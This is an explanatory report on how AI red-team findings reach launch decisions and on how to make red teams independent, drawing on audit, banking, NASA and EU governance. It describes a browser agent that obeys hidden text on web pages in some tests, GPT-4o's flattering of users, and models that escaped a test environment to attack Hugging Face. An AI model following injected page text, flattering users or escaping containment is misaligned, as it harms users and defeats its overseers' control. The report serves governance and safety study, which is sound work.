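# Independent AI red teams: who can delay a launch, how findings reach the board, and when they must be fixed

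## What an AI red team does and who decides on a launch

An AI red team is a group that attacks an AI system on its owner's behalf to find out how it fails. The name comes from military war games, where a red team played the enemy, and spread to AI through computer security. By 2024 every major developer of AI models claimed to do some red teaming, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator. The team produces findings, which are documented weaknesses or harmful behaviours with evidence of how often and under what conditions they occur. Other people in the company normally decide whether to fix a weakness, launch with it or delay the launch, and some of them are also responsible for the product's release date.

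### What the team attacks

A red team may attack a model on its own, the safeguards around it, or a finished product that gives the model tools. Microsoft's team, which dates from 2018, mostly attacks products. Of 80 operations since 2021, 45% targeted apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots (Microsoft's word for AI assistants), according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*.

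Safeguards are the filters, refusals and permission checks that limit what users can do with a model. They need separate tests because a company can release the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Someone who bypasses these safeguards can use abilities that Anthropic meant to withhold, and testing the model without the safeguards can't measure how hard they are to bypass.

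Tools give an AI app more ways to fail. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that an app may exchange data with a search engine or a weather service, and that attacking the language model alone will not expose weaknesses in those exchanges. Part of the problem is how language models take in text. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants in red-teaming events. One explained that a model receives its instructions and the user's input in the same place, so input can pass for instructions. Text on a web page that the model reads can pass for instructions too.

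### How red teaming differs from other tests

Routine evaluation relies heavily on benchmarks, which give every model the same fixed list of prompts and usually score the answers automatically, so that anyone can compare the results. Red teamers change their prompts in response to the answers and probe further where they find a problem. Ofcom notes that this makes it hard to compare one exercise with another.

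A penetration test looks for ways into a particular computer system and is one of the checks a careful company runs before any release. A security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that much so-called AI red teaming amounts to such checks done late, whereas a red team is meant to look for problems nobody has considered. Some teams don't meet that standard. A tester at a Chinese social media company told Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, that he and his colleagues each monitor a comment-writing bot's output for a set of keywords and discuss only what is on the list.

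Outside testers may be contractors, academics or hackers who earn a bounty for each flaw. They can supply knowledge that the company lacks. Before releasing GPT-4, for example, OpenAI had 50 domain experts spend 10 to 40 hours each on it, according to Ofcom. But outside testers often have to sign confidentiality agreements, and Singh and colleagues found that companies rarely told them what had changed as a result of their work. Staff testers can follow up on a finding in person. However, one of Ren and colleagues' interviewees observed that people who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs where the developers have already built defences. A staff tester may also report to the manager whose product is under test.

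### What a usable finding contains

Microsoft breaks an attack down into components that include the actor (hostile or harmless), the technique, the weakness in the system, and the downstream effect. The system under test is also a component, according to SC Media. Including harmless actors is sensible because a system can misbehave when nobody is attacking it.

Testers usually accompany this description with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harm. The rate means little without the test conditions, such as the model version, the safeguards in force and the number of tries. A single startling example seldom persuades anyone. One interviewee told Singh and colleagues that people push back against making policy on one example, so testers look for similar examples and a pattern.

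In a hypothetical case, a company is two weeks from launching a browser agent, an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and fills in forms for its user. A red team researcher places hidden text on test pages, where the model reads it but a person would not see it. In 12 of 200 attempts, the agent follows the hidden text instead of the user's request. Because the agent works inside the user's accounts, it could send a message or make a purchase that the user never wanted.

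The attacks succeeded in 6% of 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true rate is probably between about 3.5% and 10%. That range applies only to these attacks on these pages, not to a day's ordinary browsing.

Real products have had rates both above and below 6%. In 2025 Anthropic's safeguards cut the rate of successful attacks on its Chrome agent from 23.6% to 11.2%, and the company still held back general release, as eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives a rate below 0.08% for a later configuration with Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios for the newer Opus 5. These figures come from different sets of attacks, so they are not directly comparable, but a 6% rate would be a poor result for a leading developer at the end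 of 2026.

### From the test to the launch decision

Job titles vary between companies. In the invented company, the process starts with the researcher, who records all 200 attempts and writes up the 12 failures. A finding can be lost before this stage if managers stop the test. A contractor told Ren and colleagues about a test of weather-prediction software in which his team got in through a back door and paused the sensors linked to the AI system. The team had also generated fake weather disasters, which the leaders at first liked as material for social media. Later the leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

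The red team lead then checks that the result repeats, proposes a severity rating and decides how hard to press the issue. Pressure at this level can be subtle. Another contractor told Ren and colleagues that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team, the defenders, win to save trouble later. The lead may also ask for more measurement, often with good reason. Someone then has to choose what to measure first, which delays everything else. If launch is two weeks away, waiting for a better estimate can delay the finding until after launch.

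The product owner, the manager responsible for the agent and its launch date, has to find engineers for the remediation, the work that removes the weakness or reduces its risk to an agreed level. At this point people start to argue about whether the attack is realistic. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a weakness that takes a long exchange to expose, such as more than 20 turns, because ordinary users do not behave like that. That argument is weak against hidden text, because the victim only has to send the agent to the page that contains it. There are better reasons for delay. Practitioners told Singh and colleagues that models have no definitive patch and that the repair often lies in the software around the model, which takes time to change. So the product owner may put the work on the roadmap, the schedule of planned work whose dates and priorities the product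 team can change. The finding is then recorded and assigned to someone, but it no longer affects the launch.

The security chief sees the finding alongside problems from the rest of the company and may accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. By then the write-up has probably been cut to a line in a summary. The 12 failures in 200 may have been replaced by a true but vaguer statement that the agent occasionally follows page content and that a fix is on the way.

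The safety committee, a group of senior staff, then reviews the launch. It is likely to begin with the company's safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) illustrates what such a policy covers. Before releasing a potentially frontier model, OpenAI checks whether it could cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. A finding carries more weight if it concerns a risk the framework covers. The framework may not cover an agent that obeys hidden text in 6% of tests, and the committee can then correctly report that nothing in the framework prevents the launch.

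The chief executive makes the final decision, probably from a page or two of results that mostly look good. OpenAI faced such a choice in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked fine and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update based on those users' reactions. Within days it was clear that the model flattered people and fed their doubts and anger, and on 28 April the company began to withdraw the update.

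OpenAI later said the launch was the wrong call, but didn't name the person or committee that made it. In fairness to them, the testers' unease fell well short of a usable finding, because they didn't say how often the problem occurred and nobody had flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI also had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, and it used its tests for misbehaviour such as deception more to track progress than to block launches. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the user tests look good.

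At the invented company, the board of directors does not vote on launches, and it hears of the 12 failures only if someone lower in the company thinks they are worth reporting.

### Who gains from launching on time

These losses mostly push towards launching, because the people who handle the finding do not bear its consequences equally. For the product owner, a delay is certain and immediate, and colleagues will know whose product it was. The harm from a misled browser agent is uncertain, comes later, and falls mostly on users and on people who deal with those users but never chose the product.

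Late testing makes the conflict worse. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' interviewees described red teaming that began only after the developers had built the software, and four described red teaming that began just before release, when any finding about the basic design means expensive rework. One tester reported a running joke at her company that the product director and the red team are always on opposing sides. Red teams also tend to be smaller and more junior than the teams whose work they test. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the firm aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because that would keep regulators away and the safest firm sacrifices customer experience.

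The interests overlap to some extent. No product owner wants users to find faults in the first week, and one person Singh and colleagues interviewed thought that this fear drives much of the investment in testing before launch. The fear probably works best at prompting tests for failures that appear quickly and that anyone can trace to the product. An odd purchase made weeks later, after the agent visited a doctored page, may be slow to come to light and hard to trace.

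It is hard to say how common the cruder kinds of pressure are. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people, all working in China, and recruited some through other participants. More than half had under a year's experience of red teaming, and several were university researchers. Their accounts are good evidence of how a finding gets softened, but weak evidence about the largest American developers. Researchers generally have trouble getting access. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which draws on 22 interviews, notes that industry red teaming often takes place in confidential settings where researchers have little chance to observe it.

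### Findings that lead to no change

Red-team findings often lead to no change even when nobody suppresses them. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that red teaming was "kind of a waste of time" where developers had no process for using the results in their work. An outside tester recalled hearing that the developers might use his team's prompts to update the safety filters, and perhaps revise the content policy, but he never learned whether they did either. Most of these interviews date from 2023, when the practice was young, and some companies will have better processes now.

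One obstacle they describe is less likely to have gone away. A model developer said that the people who know how to reduce a harm work in training, far upstream of the people near the customer who have the power to reduce it. At the invented company, the training team might make the model more resistant to hidden text, but the product team controls what the agent may do without asking its user, so each team can reasonably regard the 12 failures as the other's problem.

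Experts told Ofcom that firms find it hard to add safeguards after a red-team exercise, and that some skip this step because they are eager to deploy. Ofcom also found that some companies had delayed or restricted a release because of red teaming. OpenAI, for example, limited access to Voice Engine, which produces synthetic speech, after small tests showed a high risk of misuse. Anthropic's decision to keep its Chrome agent in a pilot is a similar case. Findings can therefore change a launch when someone with authority over it acts on them.

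A company can get some credit just for having a red team. CSET observes that people hear a promise to red-team a model as an assurance that the model will be safe. Red-teaming cannot give that assurance, because it can prove that a model has weaknesses but not that it has none. It also doesn't fix the weaknesses it finds.

*Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop that the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held to inform the UK government. It describes red teaming as one tool among several for identifying and managing risk, "not a governance mechanism in itself", and concludes that any legal mandate should cover a company's risk management as a whole. The browser-agent team has done its job once it has documented 12 failures in 200 attempts, and whether the agent launches in two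 weeks depends on who has the authority to stop it.

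## What makes a red team independent

A red team is independent to the extent that the people who want to launch a product cannot control what the team tests, sees or reports. Independence does not give the team power over the launch, so a company can still launch after receiving a complete and honest report.

Five questions are more useful than an organisation chart for judging a red team's independence: who hires and removes its lead, who sets its budget and pay, who chooses what it tests, what access it has, and who may edit or suppress its report. The same team often does well on some of these and badly on others. Companies tend to demonstrate independence with a chart that shows the safety team as a separate unit, but such a chart shows little beyond who reports to whom.

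### Five tests of independence

Suppose that at the invented company with the browser agent, the head of product appoints the red team lead. The lead knows who decides on promotions and may, without being asked, give the 12 failures in 200 attempts a milder severity rating. It would be safer for a board committee, or an executive with no stake in the launch date, to appoint the lead. The same safeguard should apply to removing the lead, including by reorganisation, because a company that cannot easily dismiss the lead can still abolish the post.

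The budget determines how much the team can measure. Another 600 attempts with the same share of failures would narrow the likely range for the true rate from 3.5–10% to about 4.5–8%, which leaves less room for argument. A product manager who controls the team's computing budget can therefore keep a finding vague without editing the report. Pay affects the researcher more directly, because someone whose bonus depends on shipping by the end of the quarter may lose money by documenting a serious failure.

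Scope is harder to judge, because product owners often know which features are new and fragile, and a sensible red team listens to them. But the team is less independent if the owner can also rule out tests. If the owner excludes hidden-text attacks as unrealistic, the team's report can be accurate and still miss an attack that works.

Besides access to the finished product, a red team may need earlier versions of the model, the model without its safeguards, the logs, and time with the engineers who built it. Outside testers tend to get the least access, even though they are not company employees.

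Control over the report is the easiest kind to overlook, because a company can have a detail removed without changing the conclusions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download (METR, 2025). OpenAI does not appoint METR's leaders, but it reviewed METR's post before publication and asked METR to remove a reference to differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, because it treats such drafts as confidential. The reference was part of METR's discussion of how OpenAI had responded to a recommendation for clear criteria on its risk thresholds. METR kept its conclusions and disclosed the edit, which is much better than a silent cut, but OpenAI still influenced what the public learned about its response.

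A product team's own testers can often see everything and write what they like in the internal tracker, but the head of product sets their bonuses.

### Where a red team sits in the three lines model

Many companies divide up risk work using the three lines model, formerly called the three lines of defence. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes it as a way to avoid duplicated work and gaps when several departments deal with risk. The first line makes and sells the product and is ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line advises, monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which takes no direct part in core operations and gives the board independent assurance that the company's controls work. Outside auditors and regulators are even further removed from operations.

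At the browser-agent company, the product owner and the engineers are the first line, and the security chief's staff and any central risk team are the second. A red team could go in either. Testers inside the product team hear about design changes early and can get a small flaw fixed the same afternoon, but they report to the manager whose launch they might delay. A central red team in the second line is more independent of the product team and can compare the browser agent with the company's other products.

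However, the second line also helps the people it is supposed to challenge. If the red team designs a filter against hidden text and then tests it, the team is evaluating its own work. A company can reduce this problem by assigning design and testing to different people.

A red team that works with engineers every week should rarely be part of internal audit, because the auditors could not then check it independently. Auditors can still commission their own attack to see whether the ordinary testing catches what it should, but more often they would examine the process. For the hidden-text finding, an auditor might check whether the safety committee saw the figure of 12 in 200 or only the word "occasionally", and whether anyone changed the severity rating along the way.

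According to Schuett, most listed companies have adopted the model, and it is especially popular in finance. He notes that it has critics but cites a judgement that it remains "the most carefully articulated risk management system". The model can still give false comfort, because each line may relax if it expects another to catch the problem.

### Internal audit at AI developers

Schuett uses "internal audit" in the corporate governance sense, to mean a specific function that evaluates risk management, is separate from senior management, and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. This is narrower than the loose sense, which covers any check by a company's own staff. A red team that reports to the head of research may do excellent internal checks and still fall outside Schuett's definition.

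Schuett argues for internal audit because AI developers' risks are hard to manage. Dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and a company has few good ways to stop a deployed model from causing harm. Developers also did not seem to follow established practice in risk governance. Internal audit could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett calls it an "obvious first step" that might not be sufficient.

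The empirical evidence for internal audit comes from other industries, where studies cited by Schuett associate it with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and lower perceived risk. This may be partly because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors. The results also may not fully carry over to AI, because a forged invoice is easier to recognise than a badly designed test for a dangerous capability. Schuett found no earlier research on the benefits and limits of internal audit at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

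He also lists limits of audit: it adds friction, senior management can capture it, and its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise an ineffective practice. Capture is the most serious of these for a red team that hopes to rely on audit. An audit chief may formally report to the board while depending on the chief executive for staff, information and a career after the job. The same five questions therefore apply to the auditors.

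In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) divide audits by what the auditors examine, and compare how quickly each type's results go out of date and how much each disrupts a launch.

| Level of audit | What auditors examine | How fast the result goes stale | Cost | Friction with launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous-capability tests, refusals, filters | Fast | High | High |
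| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release gates, escalation, overrides | Slowly | Low | Low |

Model-level audits are closest to the red team's work, since they check whether the tests reflect how the model really behaves and whether filters hold up under attack. They need scarce specialists, so governance-level audits are a cheaper place to start, but those can miss a bad test when the process around it is in order. An auditor who reviewed OpenAI's launch procedure in April 2025 could have found every required check in place for the GPT-4o update, even though the company had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy.

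Timing is a problem for audits of individual models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, so a company audited yearly would ship about three models between audits. They discuss quarterly audits, quick reviews prompted by events, and continuous auditing, and recommend different frequencies for different kinds of control. More frequent audits keep the assurance relevant but take more time from safety staff, who are often the people the developer can least spare.

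The company must also decide whether to use its own staff or outside auditors. Staff auditors pose less of a security risk than a fully outsourced team, but their independence is more open to doubt. Gomez and colleagues favour combining an in-house chief audit executive with outside specialists, which makes it easier to grant access in tiers. Some auditors might read only policies and organisation charts, while others would also see incident records, interview staff or inspect model logs and code. The paper suggests protecting the most sensitive material with time-limited access and clean rooms, which are controlled spaces for viewing information.

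The paper is a design study, and no AI developer has tested the full scheme, but its account of current practice is still useful. Most of the assurance AI developers now obtain concerns particular model capabilities or security certificates. Gomez and colleagues see little evidence that it extends to company-wide governance or to developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks.

### Effective challenge in US banking

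Banks faced a similar problem with the quantitative models they use to price assets, approve loans and estimate losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two US bank regulators, issued joint guidance on model risk that became the standard reference. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and bring about changes.

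The regulators thought effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives improve when the challengers are separate from the developers and their pay does not reward approval. Competence means enough technical knowledge to criticise the model in detail. Influence, which challengers need if their findings are to lead to changes, comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

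The regulators set banks a more demanding standard than a separate reporting line. They treated independence as a way to get incentives right, and told banks to judge it by actions and outcomes as well as structure. They allowed developers and users to do some of the validation, provided that an independent person critically reviewed it. They also wanted control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use, and gave internal audit the separate job of assessing whether the whole arrangement worked.

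Guidance of this kind never bound banks the way a regulation does, and US regulators have since reconsidered it. A bank would need the current version, but the 2011 text remains a good account of the idea. Under that text, the browser agent's engineers could repeat the hidden-text test themselves, but someone who gains nothing from the launch would have to check how they did it. The check would also cover what had changed as a result of earlier findings. If nothing had changed in two years, a well-designed organisation chart would be poor evidence of independence.

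Banks can often compare a model's forecasts with actual losses, but an AI red team has no comparable record for a rare catastrophe. The developer therefore has to rely more heavily than a bank does on good incentives and competent people.

### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The design requirements did not allow foam to come off, but it had done so on earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue. After a large piece came off in October 2002, the shuttle programme declined to class the event as an in-flight anomaly, which would have brought more formal scrutiny.

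The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its August 2003 report that NASA's safety staff had their own offices and titles but depended on the shuttle programme for resources and could not carry out detailed analyses independently. They would therefore have failed the test on budget. The board also concluded that pressure on cost and schedule could influence safety discussions without anyone intending it.

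The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical engineering authority for the shuttle, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for the programme's schedule or cost. The authority would own the technical requirements, and only it could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a requirement. It would also run the hazard-reporting system, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. The board separately recommended that NASA's headquarters safety office have direct authority over the shuttle's safety organisation, with independent resources.

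Control over waivers and anomalies fixes a weakness that separate pay alone would leave. In October 2002, the people who wanted to keep flying could also decide how seriously to classify the foam. Under the board's plan, they could still argue that the foam was harmless, but they would have to persuade engineers who had no schedule to protect. An AI company could do the same by letting the red team, or someone else outside the product line, assign a severity rating that the product owner cannot change.

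NASA created a technical authority after the Columbia accident and later reorganised it into separate branches for engineering, safety and health, with funding independent of individual programmes. The specialists still work alongside programme staff. The comparison with AI has limits because an authority over waivers can do little without written requirements. Shuttle engineers had written requirements that no foam should come off, but AI developers often have no agreed limit on how often an agent may obey a stranger's hidden instructions.

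### What the EU Code asks

The European Union applies some of these ideas to AI in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, those that may pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm. Commitment 8 requires companies that sign to define who is responsible for managing these risks at each level of the organisation and to give those people adequate resources.

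The division resembles the three lines model. One person owns the risk, another supports and monitors the work, and a third person or body provides assurance that the process is adequate. The board, or an equivalent body, oversees all three. Gomez and colleagues point out that signatories must report the results of these assessments to that body but may choose how to source and structure the assurance. For instance, a company could appoint a head of internal audit and also use outside specialists.

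Under one arrangement the Code accepts, the executive who supports and monitors risk management is not also responsible for the core business that may produce the risk, such as research and product development. The Code also asks companies to give the staff who assess risks enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking. These provisions address reporting lines, resources and incentives, but they leave companies considerable freedom to decide who chooses a red team's targets and who edits its report.

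### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Its work overlapped with red teaming. A reorganisation in the summer of 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge a team's independence.

OpenAI began reorganising its safety teams in July. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wired report that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in a new post, vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese, according to Gizmodo. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research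 lead.

On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI's models had recently escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* repeats the newspaper's report that staff were anxious, including one source who worried that colleagues were "not focused enough on the ball".

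OpenAI denied the central claim the next day. Constantin (2026) added a spokesperson's statement to the top of *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin conceded that OpenAI should have been asked for comment before publication.

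Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams had taken responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The Financial Times did not report that the work had stopped, and Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists, which may depend partly on whether several specialists who report to the same executive count as a team.

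Constantin's main criticism was that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. In OpenAI's account, Jain has that view. Whether one executive can do the job depends on details missing from both accounts, such as how much staff time Jain can direct across subjects and whether anyone tests for risks that span them. If a model helps with both hacking and biology, specialists in each might test their own subject well and still miss the combined risk.

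The July change in reporting lines, which nobody disputes, matters more for independence than the August argument. A research executive announced the new structure, and the safety teams reported through someone responsible for research. OpenAI's August statement did not indicate that this had changed. The EU Code describes an executive who monitors risk without running research. A vice-president of research and safety seems a poor match for that role, although the Code allows other arrangements and OpenAI, which signed it, may have given the role to somebody else.

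The reorganisation may well have improved access. Public information does not show who controls the specialists' budget, who can change their conclusions, or how their work reaches the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal body for reviewing such risks. It also does not show that the old Preparedness team was independent, since a company can keep a well-known team for years while its research chief decides what the team studies.

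### Expertise, early access and trust

OpenAI's leaders defended the changes as good for safety. Chen wanted safety work to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). CTech reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, spoke of integrating research, safety, security and model development more deeply.

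A serious objection to separate red teams is that working apart from developers limits what testers know. The researchers who know most about a model are usually the ones who train it, and an outside tester may learn about a dangerous design months too late to change it easily. Separation also reduces trust. Engineers who see the red team as police may share only what they must, even if they would tell a colleague at the next desk about an odd result that nobody has written up.

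The case for early access is especially strong. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. A tester who sees only the finished model cannot examine those monitors and procedures.

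There is a case for putting testers close to the work, but the research chief does not need to control their pay, appointments and reports. Embedded staff with an outside reporting line could keep most of the access and give up less independence. In November 2026 OpenAI began testing this idea with the outside organisations Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out what they will study: whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according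 to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

These assessors are independent in hiring, since their own organisations appoint them. Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, so readers can learn when it lacked something it needed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The programme also has cool-off periods, a common protection against assessors going easy on a future employer.

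Access is the weaker part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz reached a similar view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but credited OpenAI with choosing credible partners and starting voluntarily. Apollo's own description refers to "scoped rules of access", which suggests narrower access than an employee on the relevant team would have.

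Because the programme is voluntary, OpenAI also has a form of removal power. It cannot fire Apollo's staff, but it can decline to invite them back after four months. An assessor who hopes for a longer second visit has some reason to avoid antagonising the company during the first. A legal right of entry or a multi-year contract would weaken that incentive.

A company could use the same design for its own red team. At the browser-agent company, a researcher could sit with the product engineers from the first design meeting, while an executive outside the product line set the researcher's pay and the board's audit committee had to approve any dismissal. The researcher might still grow too fond of the engineers, so the company could rotate people between products. Each move would sacrifice some of the expertise that justified placing the researcher with the engineers, so a year or two in each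 post seems a reasonable compromise.

A red team with good access and protected jobs can still lack influence, which is the problem the bank regulators identified. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in development decisions.

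## Who can delay or stop a launch

Someone who objects to a launch may be able to advise the person who decides, place a hold on the launch, veto it, or appeal to someone who can reverse the decision. A company can call any of these powers "oversight", so it helps to ask who can overrule the objector, how quickly they can do so, and what happens if nobody acts.

### Four powers over a launch

Suppose the red team lead at the browser-agent company thinks 12 failures in 200 attempts justify a delay. If the lead can only advise, the chief executive can reject the advice or not answer it. If everyone is too busy to respond in the next two weeks, the agent launches on schedule.

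Under a hold, the agent stays off the market during the same busy fortnight. The hold lasts until a named executive lifts it or the engineers meet a stated condition, such as a failure rate below 0.5% on the same kind of page. To show that with 95% confidence, they would need about 600 attempts in a row without a failure. A hold is a fairly weak power, because the executive can lift it within the hour. But the executive has to decide to lift it, and colleagues can later ask why.

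A veto is a refusal that the people who want to launch cannot overrule. A determined chief executive would have to get the rule changed or replace the person who holds the veto, which takes time and is hard to hide. If the holder doesn't respond, the launch is blocked when the rule requires their signature but can go ahead when the rule only gives them a right to object.

An appeal goes to someone who can overturn the original decision, such as a committee of the board. The original decision usually stands until the committee can meet. If the agent launches on Monday and the committee meets on Thursday, the committee can order a withdrawal but cannot undo three days of unwanted purchases. Withdrawing a model that the public can download achieves little, because other people already have copies.

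| Power | Who can overrule it | How fast | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Whoever decides on the launch | At once | The launch goes ahead |
| Hold | The executive named in the rule | Hours to weeks | The launch waits |
| Veto | Nobody who wants to launch, unless they change the rule or the holder | Weeks to months | The product stays unreleased |
| Appeal | Usually nobody inside the company | When the higher body meets | The original decision stands |

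### OpenAI's decision rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers models that might cause severe harm, has unusually explicit rules in Appendix B about who decides on a launch. Staff first test a model and send a report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a set of company leaders. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, staff also report on its safeguards, including how well they work and what risk remains.

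The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

The chief executive or their designee makes the final decision, may accept any residual risk, and can decide without the group's participation. Appendix B states that the group cannot "filibuster", so a launch does not have to wait for the results when the group asks for another round of tests.

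The Safety Advisory Group mainly advises. It also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and has the final say on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. That decision matters because a model outside the framework never reaches the rest of the process. But OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, so a member who objects too often may not be reappointed.

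The rule against filibusters is defensible, because a group that could keep asking for tests would in practice have a veto without having to defend a refusal. A company may also need to act quickly when it discovers a danger, and Appendix B has a fast track for that. But OpenAI could also have prevented endless delay by letting the group hold a launch for a short, fixed period.

The board can reverse a decision or require a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. However, Appendix B sets no deadline for the board to act and does not require a launch to wait until it does. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, but a member of the advisory group who was only overruled has no separate way to take the matter to the board.

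In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with a High level of dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under Appendix B, however, the chief executive or a delegate decides what counts as sufficient. The promise also covers only extreme cases. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would exclude a browser agent that makes unwanted purchases.

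These are still the latest published rules. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European requirements. It covers somewhat smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage, and commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose residual risk is unacceptable. California law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But the new document refers readers back to Appendix B for the details of who approves a deployment.

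OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and would involve outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, making it the company's first model at the highest threshold. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger protections against misuse, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The framework allows this because it requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so the launch depends on whoever judges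 whether the safeguards are adequate.

### The board committee's power to delay

In September 2024 OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of its board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said the committee, along with the full board, would oversee model launches and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns (a "hold" in this report).

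The attorneys general of Delaware and California strengthened that power in October 2025, when they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. Such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. As conditions, the committee had to stay part of the nonprofit that controls the company, and it had to have authority to require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may observe meetings of the commercial company's board but not sit on it. On safety questions, that board's directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' returns.

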